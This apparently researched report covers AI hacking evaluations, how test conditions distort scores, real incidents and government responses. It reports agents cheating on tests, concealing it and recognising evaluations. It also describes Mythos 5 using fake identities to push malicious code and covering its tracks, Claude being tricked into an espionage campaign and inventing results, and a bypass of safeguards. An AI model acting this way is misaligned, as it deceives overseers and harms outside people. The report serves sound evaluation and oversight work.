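The strongest evidence that open-weight models have caught up with the spring's closed models comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged the Anthropic model by about four months, or five until its weights became public, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

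In UK tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in two of ten, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The results are close, but ten attempts per model are too few to rank them. On a harder version of the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

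General benchmarks suggest that the same model barely lags the frontier. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra had solved in every completed run.

This contrast could mean that general benchmarks overstate how capable Chinese models are, as CAISI's results for V4 Pro suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking could also be partly deliberate. According to Maier, Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. If so, Chinese developers may be closer to the frontier than their published models are. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skill back in.

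GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so by early December open-weight models had trailed it on Zero Energy for about three months. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

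## How much do the results depend on how the test is run?

A better scaffold can raise a model's success rate by almost ten percentage points, and changing the instructions can affect scores by more than the difference between rival models. Testers' usual margins of error cover neither effect. Some test conditions make models look weaker than they are, and others make them look stronger. Many of these conditions affect new models differently from old ones, so they can distort trends as well as individual scores.

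### Conditions that lower scores

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. Testers use the term "elicitation" for trying to get a model's best performance.

AISI measured the effect of elicitation on hacking by spending two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. It changed the instructions, the agent's tool for running commands, and how the agent organises long tasks. With the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the improvement in the best models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks between early 2024 and 2025, though the two figures come from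 different sets of tasks. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the original scaffold needed.

AISI does not make clear whether it measured this gain on the same practice tasks it used to develop the scaffold. If it did, part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

Scaffolds have also made a large difference in software engineering. SWE-bench is a public test in which agents fix faults in real programs. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate on it by almost 40% over the strongest model in a simple scaffold. Even a new generation of models in simple scaffolds did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell why. Models may need less help than before, the test may be close to saturation, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest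 models.

Instructions can affect scores even when they add no information about the task. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a short prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower. By comparison, the best and worst of the five models in CAISI's results were less than four percentage points apart on each of the three tests.

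Refusals also lower scores, and testers do not always remove all of them. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked the developers' separate safety filters, but it did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse. Anyone with an open model's weights can remove that tendency, so CAISI's results may understate what such a person could get GLM-5.2 to do.

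Results can also be inaccurate because of the version tested, since a developer may improve a model after AISI has tested it. Testers can also weaken an open-weight model by setting it up badly on their own servers. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to offer the same version to its customers. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had made the model noticeably worse.

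### Conditions that raise scores

**Contamination** means that a model has seen the test questions or their answers in training. It may have affected Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI calls uncontaminated.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public, checked version of SWE-bench, CAISI's scores were 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On the private PortBench, they were 42% and 78%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, so the 100% ceiling doesn't explain why the gap differs. Contamination could, but the tests also measure different skills, since SWE-bench Verified involves fixing a fault in a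 program and PortBench involves rewriting a whole program in another language.

Cheating has become a bigger problem as testers have given agents more tools. An agent with internet access can look up answers it never saw in training. Scale AI, which tests models, caught agents doing this. Blocking Hugging Face, the website that hosts many of the tests, lowered their performance by about 15%, according to NIST. Other agents have altered the code that scores their work, or found a bug's fix in the records of later versions of the program.

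*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how CAISI searched its past tests for cheating. Reading every transcript would have taken people too long, so CAISI built a tool in which several AI models review each transcript and staff check what the models flag. The models became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Before that, they had flagged legitimate ways of finding a hidden piece of text as cheating.

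In its search, CAISI found gaps in its own rules, which it describes in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The rules for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, did not forbid models from looking up solutions. CVE-Bench requires a model to exploit a particular known flaw, but the rules did not exclude other attacks, so a model could pass by knocking the target offline with a generic attack. CAISI has since added rules against both.

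In AISI's July 2026 results, every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. If that is a share of all attempts, cheating could have added at most 14 percentage points to the model's score, and that much only if every shortcut worked and the model would otherwise have failed each time.

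Some of what testers count as cheating is still relevant to security. A model that copies a published answer has shown little hacking skill, but one that breaks into a server through a flaw the testers overlooked has still broken in. If testers disqualify both, the test measures the intended skill more accurately but becomes a worse guide to what an attacker could achieve.

Simplified environments, such as simulated networks with no staff to respond to alarms, raise scores as well.

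### When evaluators disagree

CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets. In 2025 it also discovered that it was allowing internet access on this test while others were not. Internet access should raise scores, so it can't explain why CAISI's are lower. CAISI noticed the difference only by reading other evaluators' posted transcripts, because the test's documentation was unclear about which setting to use.

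Even CAISI's own results for the same model can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of that model, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and 24% in the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI carried out with AISI. For the first result, CAISI used its own reconstruction of the test, allowed 300 messages per task and switched on a feature called AutoNudge. A change to any of these settings could explain the difference, but there is no direct evidence that any of them changed.

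The difference of about 2.6 points could also plausibly be due to chance, because the standard error looks too small. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each of 41 browser flaws. If CAISI made three attempts at each flaw and treated every flag as an independent result, the standard error would be 0.9 points. But many of the flags mark stages of the same attack, so a model that fails at an early stage will usually miss several flags at once. The true standard error is therefore probably larger.

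### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. This could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. AISI has confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier, can sandbag subtly when told to.

AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests, including the models' written reasoning, for signs that models were sandbagging without being told to. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

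This result is only partly reassuring, because models often cheated in AISI's hacking tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. They might also underperform without mentioning it. AISI has tried a second method, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. On small models, this worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the text did worse as the tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model that was using tools. One reason may be that deliberate failures are hard to tell apart from honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

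Test results are harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested, even though it may try just as hard. In one experiment, an agent worked out from its surroundings and its knowledge of AISI's work that it was in a test environment. AISI warned that such an agent may not behave as it would in ordinary use. Developers' system cards from 2026, including OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra, report more signs that models know when they are being tested.

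Recognising a test probably affects a model's results more on tests of behaviour than on tests of skill. A model that recognises a test may follow the rules more closely, but this won't help it solve a hacking puzzle beyond its ability.

### How test conditions distort a trend

As with errors in human completion times, these errors change the slope of a trend only if they grow or shrink over time.

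| Source of error | Effect on scores | Likely effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffolds | Lower | Too steep since late 2024, if newer models need less help |
| Fixed token budget | Lower | Too shallow, because newer models make better use of extra tokens |
| Refusals | Lower | Too shallow, if newer models refuse more |
| Contamination | Higher | Too steep, as public tests spread into training data |
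| Cheating | Higher | Too steep, if more capable models cheat more |
| Sandbagging | Lower | Too shallow, if it becomes more common |

Some evidence supports the assumption about cheating. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

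A change in the testers' methods can be mistaken for a change in the models. Suppose the true doubling time is eight months and testers switch to a better scaffold partway through a two-year trend, without retesting the older models. If the new scaffold raises a success rate from 50% to 60%, it lengthens the time horizon by about two-thirds of a doubling (assuming, as before, that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8). The trend would show about 3.7 doublings instead of three, and the doubling time would appear to be six and a half months.

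Errors of this size matter when comparing doubling times as close as five and six months. But they are too small to explain most of the growth since 2023, including the rise of roughly 40 percentage points on AISI's private apprentice-level tasks.

### Official guidance

NIST has published two documents on these problems. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are tests that software can run and score. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced it in January as a draft for public comment. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing a test that suits its purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test or use AI.

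Under the draft, testers should make results comparable between models and also consider how to get the best performance from each one. These aims can conflict, because a scaffold tailored to one model helps that model perform at its best but makes a fair comparison with others harder.

NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, covers statistical models and error bars. One error bar applies to a fixed set of questions, and a wider one applies to similar questions in general. Neither accounts for how the results would change with a different scaffold or prompt. To estimate that, testers have to rerun the test under different conditions.

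Researchers at Princeton recommended just that in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want testers to repeat each task several times, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and introduce faults such as a tool that stops responding. They also propose reporting four aspects of reliability alongside accuracy:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing each time
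- robustness, or how well it copes with changed conditions
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause

One study tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when a request was reworded.

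That seems to conflict with the finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models solve hacking tasks more consistently. But the Princeton measure combines consistency with robustness and predictability, and the two studies used different tasks and mostly different periods. The Princeton proposal to vary the wording would also help security testers see how much of a score depends on one particular prompt.

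### The incident of summer 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent in a hacking test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and disclosed the incident in August.

To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the task, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

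In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, as it normally did in such tests. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

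AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

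The incident also raised doubts about the scores, because testers normally treat repeated runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If one run can help the next, later runs may score higher than they should, and ten successes are weaker evidence than they appear.

Since the pause in its riskiest hacking tests, AISI has had to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It also watches tests as they run and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) gave similar advice to other organisations that test models with reduced safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing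 emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying on instructions or a model's own safeguards to contain the model.

These precautions make new results harder to compare with old ones. Agents without the internet can't download a missing tool or read a manual, so their scores may fall. They also can't look up answers, which makes their successes more convincing. As a compromise, CAISI runs coding tests fully offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software downloads and approved websites. That should preserve most legitimate uses, since CAISI found that agents mainly used the internet to install software.

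If a live monitor stops an agent for approaching a real person, AISI can count the run as a failure or exclude it. Counting it as a failure would understate the threat, because real attackers routinely deceive people, but excluding it would remove the runs in which agents were most persistent.

AISI could measure the effect of the new rules by testing the same models on the same networks with and without approved internet access. The recent jump still showed up in AISI's results after models lost this access, because both of OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, without the internet. Losing access may hurt weaker models more, which could make the gap between them and the best models look wider than under the old rules.

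## What do test scores say about harm in the world?

Test scores show that models have gained skills an attacker could use, but not how often anyone will use them or how much damage will follow. In hacking, these gains have also appeared outside tests. Spies used a model for hacking in 2025, AI helped people find a record number of software flaws in 2026, and unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Defenders made most of the publicly known discoveries, though attackers have good reason to hide theirs.

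### From a skill to an attack

To cause harm with a model, someone usually has to get access to it, get past its safeguards, supply whatever it lacks and overcome the target's defences. Published tests cover some of these steps more thoroughly than others.

| Step | What an attacker needs | What published tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A model that can do the task | Most tests measure this |
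| Access | An account, a stolen copy or an open-weight model | The open-weight lag gives a rough date for open access |
| Safeguards | A way past refusals, filters and monitoring | Experts test these separately |
| Intent and means | A motive, money, materials and people | Uplift studies cover some of the missing skill, but not motive |
| Target | Defences that fail | Very little, since simulated networks have had nobody responding to alarms |

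AISI warns readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast, because its tests leave out some factors that determine real-world impact. So a doubling of the time horizon does not imply a doubling of harm. A model that solves harder puzzles may greatly help a ransomware gang that lacks hackers but do little for one that already has skilled hackers and a stock of stolen passwords.

Some safeguards have improved a lot. AISI needed about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat the biological safeguards of one leading model as it had needed for another released six months earlier. Safeguards improved much less at some companies and on topics other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to misuse, so a government can't assume that safeguards will keep up with capabilities.

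### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign run largely by its own model, Claude. In its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

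Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary of Anthropic's account by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had deceived it into treating the work as defensive testing. People chose the targets and made a few key decisions in each attack, such as when to move from scouting a network to breaking in. Claude also made up some results. Some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

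The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to hours of skilled work, and the group had no other bottleneck, Claude could have let the same people run five to ten times as many attacks. If it refers to the number of commands, Claude may have saved much less work, because the few decisions left to people may have been the difficult ones.

Outside security researchers questioned the account. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can search for in their own records), so outsiders had little to check. Some also doubted that the attackers could have got so much unsupervised work out of a model that other people found unreliable. Anthropic had commercial reasons to present its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective, although admitting that spies had misused its product was also embarrassing.

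If the account is broadly right, tests of models working alone underestimated what a skilled group could do with a model. In AISI's tests that year, models seldom got past the opening stages of an attack on a simulated network. The spies could step in when Claude got stuck, so they did not need a model that could finish an attack by itself. However, a state-backed group could have attacked some of the same targets without AI, and nobody has shown how many of the break-ins depended on Claude.

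Criminals have also started using AI to develop attacks. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw before a patch is publicly available. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

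A breach can happen without anyone intending harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the website Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

### More software flaws, but not a larger share exploited

Software flaws, unlike spying campaigns, are common enough to count. When someone reports a flaw, an authorised organisation can give it a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count for all of 2025 found 48,150.

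VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the current volume to people searching for flaws with AI. The volume has also grown because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these statistics, and because some of them have been clearing backlogs, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Those changes would not easily explain the jump at Microsoft, which has long numbered its own flaws. Microsoft published about 100 a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research unit, Talos.

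Attackers exploit very few of the flaws in the catalogue. At the time of the October analysis, they had exploited three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws. VulnCheck lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and compares the number it adds in a given period with the number of new CVE entries. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), and was still about 1.4% in mid-November.

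VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. By mid-November, the year's total was 1,363. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it added nearly 200 a month after June, more than twice the earlier rate. Better detection could explain part of that increase, but the steady 1.4% share doesn't mean attacks stayed level, because the total number of flaws was growing fast.

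The share of reported flaws that attackers exploit can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If defenders used AI to find and report 50,000 minor flaws that no attacker wanted, the share would drop sharply even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Zero Day Clock shows the counts of reported and exploited flaws side by side but does not divide one by the other, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which has increased only the count of reported flaws.

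Lists of exploited flaws have gaps too. They count each flaw once, even if attackers use it against 10,000 companies. In October, additions to the best-known list, kept by the US agency CISA, were up 37% on a year earlier, while new CVE entries were up 105%. But CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation, so some of this autumn's flaws may join the list later (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

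CISA's list also misses attacks that others have seen. In November, attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for managing medical records, within 24 hours after the flaws received CVE numbers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on VulnCheck's decoy systems over the next 23 days. None of the program's flaws was on CISA's list.

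### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

The figures for 2023 to 2025 show little sign that attackers gained from AI. Google counted 100 exploited zero-day flaws in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*. Over roughly the same period, the hacking tasks that models could complete in AISI's tests became at least six times longer. Google can only count the attacks it knows about, but it would probably have noticed a sixfold increase in attacks.

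The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. AI may have contributed, since it can help attackers work out the original flaw from its patch. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was roughly 200, about the same as in earlier years. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. If attackers were secretly finding many new flaws with AI, that share should have risen.

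VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws people found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The sample includes only flaws that someone chose to report, so it gives little information about those that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

For now, VulnCheck thinks that giving defenders access to stronger models is more likely to help them secure software than to help attackers find flaws first. It called AI's effect "real but modest", based on the first half of the year, before most of the autumn surge. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

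Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Large companies are coping with the extra reports, according to Dontje, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that the internet relies on, and they are receiving large numbers of reports. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now accept reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. That is reasonable, but it lets attackers see the flaws before a fix exists.

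Dontje expects the surge to level off. In Talos's view, AI has so far mostly found familiar kinds of mistakes in old code, and the amount of old code is limited. Developers can also use AI to check new code before releasing it. Similarly, reports of one earlier type of flaw rose for five years after researchers first recognised it in 2000, then declined. If Talos is right, defenders should be better off once they have worked through the backlog, but the next few years could be difficult for organisations that are slow to install patches.

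### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not say which methods were affected or how they found the weaknesses. They had already told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December.

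The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent. But both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, which suggests they do not see the problem as purely theoretical.

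In July, before the announcement, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, but within five months the companies were reporting weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

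Hacking puzzles cannot directly measure whether a model can discover unknown weaknesses in cryptography, because the puzzle's author already knows the weakness that the model has to find. A model that solves every puzzle might or might not be able to make such a discovery, and testers can find out only by having it work on real cryptography.

In this case, defenders seem to have made the discoveries before attackers did. Their lead may be short, because two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, and others with equally strong models could probably do the same. If open-weight models catch up as quickly in cryptography as they have in hacking, anyone could have a model capable of repeating these discoveries within months of the companies releasing theirs. Many organisations will need longer than that to replace their cryptography.

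### Biology

The public evidence on biology is mostly about what models could do for an attacker rather than how attackers have used them. It consists of written tests, a few laboratory trials with inconclusive results, and developers' own risk assessments. AISI's trends report gives no example of anyone using a model in a biological attack, but AISI wrote it to present test results and not to track crimes.

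Biological attacks are so rare that three years without one would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk. If AI had raised the chance of an attack from 1% a year to 5%, there would still be an 86% chance of three years passing without one, compared with 97% at the lower rate. Even at the higher rate, it would take about 14 years for an attack to become more likely than not.

Failed attempts may leave no public trace either. Someone might ask a model for help and then give up, or run an experiment that doesn't work, and police and intelligence agencies have reasons to keep quiet about plots they stop. Enough hacking incidents happen each month for researchers to notice a change in the rate. A government can't build up a similar record in biology without suffering the attacks it wants to prevent, so it has to rely much more on tests and laboratory trials, despite their weaknesses.

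## How have governments used the trends, and how far can they be extrapolated?

AISI's hacking trends have been poor guides to anything more than a few months ahead, and progress has been faster than both of them predicted. Governments have mostly used the evidence to support general advice, such as installing software patches faster. The most drastic step a government took in 2026 was an American order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 19 days in June. The order apparently followed a report about one model's safeguards rather than a trend or a test score.

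### Projecting the two hacking trends

AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The UK government's press release for the December 2025 trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the findings do not assess real-world risk and that the report does not aim to recommend policies. Readers may still be tempted to extrapolate from a doubling time, and the record is now long enough to check how well that would have worked.

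In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. The table shows how much longer these tasks would become at each rate.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 2.1 |
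| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 23 times | 202 times | 8.9 |

For the next few months, it hardly matters which estimate a planner uses. After a year, a one-hour horizon would have grown to just under three hours at the slower rate and nearly six at the faster one. After three years, the two projections would differ by a factor of nine.

The November and February doubling rates both turned out to be too slow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Reaching eight hours from there requires about 4.9 doublings, which would have taken until January 2029 at the November rate and September 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was already succeeding at every task of that length.

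If the starting horizon were doubled to allow for stronger models of the time, each date would be only one doubling time earlier, in spring 2028 and spring 2027. AISI has few tasks of eight hours or more, and they may be unusually easy for AI, so the error could be somewhat smaller than it looks.

AISI's published range for the doubling time, 4.1 to 5.0 months, implies growth of between 5.3 and 7.6 times in a year. The range makes no allowance for a change in the rate of progress, so it would not have helped readers anticipate the changes that seem to have occurred when reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and perhaps again in April 2026.

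METR's first trend for software tasks also underestimated progress, by a factor of about four by November 2026. A planner might reasonably allow for further underestimates, but the errors so far are not independent, because the same few companies' models caused all of them. Growth could also slow. AISI says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how well these skills will work against defended systems.

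### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts

Unlike AISI, the NCSC makes forecasts. They are about attacks rather than test scores, and they express probabilities in words. On the scale that British intelligence assessments use, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods such as phishing. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. In a second assessment, published in May 2025 and covering the period to 2027, it expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation. It also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would still have to take part.

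The first forecast is hard to check because the NCSC did not say how large the increase would be. Google's count of exploited zero-day flaws did not rise between 2023 and 2025, but that count is a poor measure of phishing. The judgement about advanced uses fits the public record, since the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed took place in 2025. The forecast about exploitation times also looks right so far, because VulnCheck measured a fall in those times in the first half of 2026.

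The forecast about full automation has held up only narrowly. No publicly known attack has been fully automated, and people still directed the 2025 espionage campaign. But by November 2026, OpenAI's Astra models could take over AISI's hardened test network by themselves, although the conditions favoured them. An organisation that took the forecast to mean it had until 2027 to prepare would have been relying on attackers being slow to use a skill that models already had. It would also have overlooked the chance of earlier attacks, which the word "unlikely" puts at about one in three.

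After the Astra results, the NCSC warned of a step change and told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reported. That warning was a response to existing results, but the NCSC also forecast that open-weight models will match today's best closed models in 2027. AISI will be able to check this forecast on the same test network.

### Advice to organisations

Governments have mostly used the evidence to give advice. In Britain, AISI measures the rate of progress and the NCSC turns the results into guidance for businesses, including advice on using AI models to find flaws in their own software.

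The most prominent warning came on 22 June 2026 from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) told business leaders that AI would transform attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." It instructed them to expose fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse the response to a break-in.

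The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. They cited no test result, doubling time or date, so nobody can say precisely what would prove the warning wrong. The lack of specifics matters little for advice of this kind, because faster patching is worthwhile whether the horizon doubles every eight months or every four, and an organisation that acts too early has still protected itself against ordinary criminals. It is mainly a problem for organisations that can't patch quickly, such as operators of industrial equipment with long update cycles. Their options depend on whether they have six months or two years, and the statement gives them little help in judging which.

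### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

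The government's order took effect at once and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. It did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), applying export law to the mere use of a model was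 unprecedented.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made testing voluntary and included a promise not to require licences. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that his officials shortened the review period from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order. The Commerce Department seems to have used separate, older powers, so it did not formally break the promise, but companies that had prepared for a voluntary system now faced a compulsory one.

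A way around Fable 5's safeguards set off the dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

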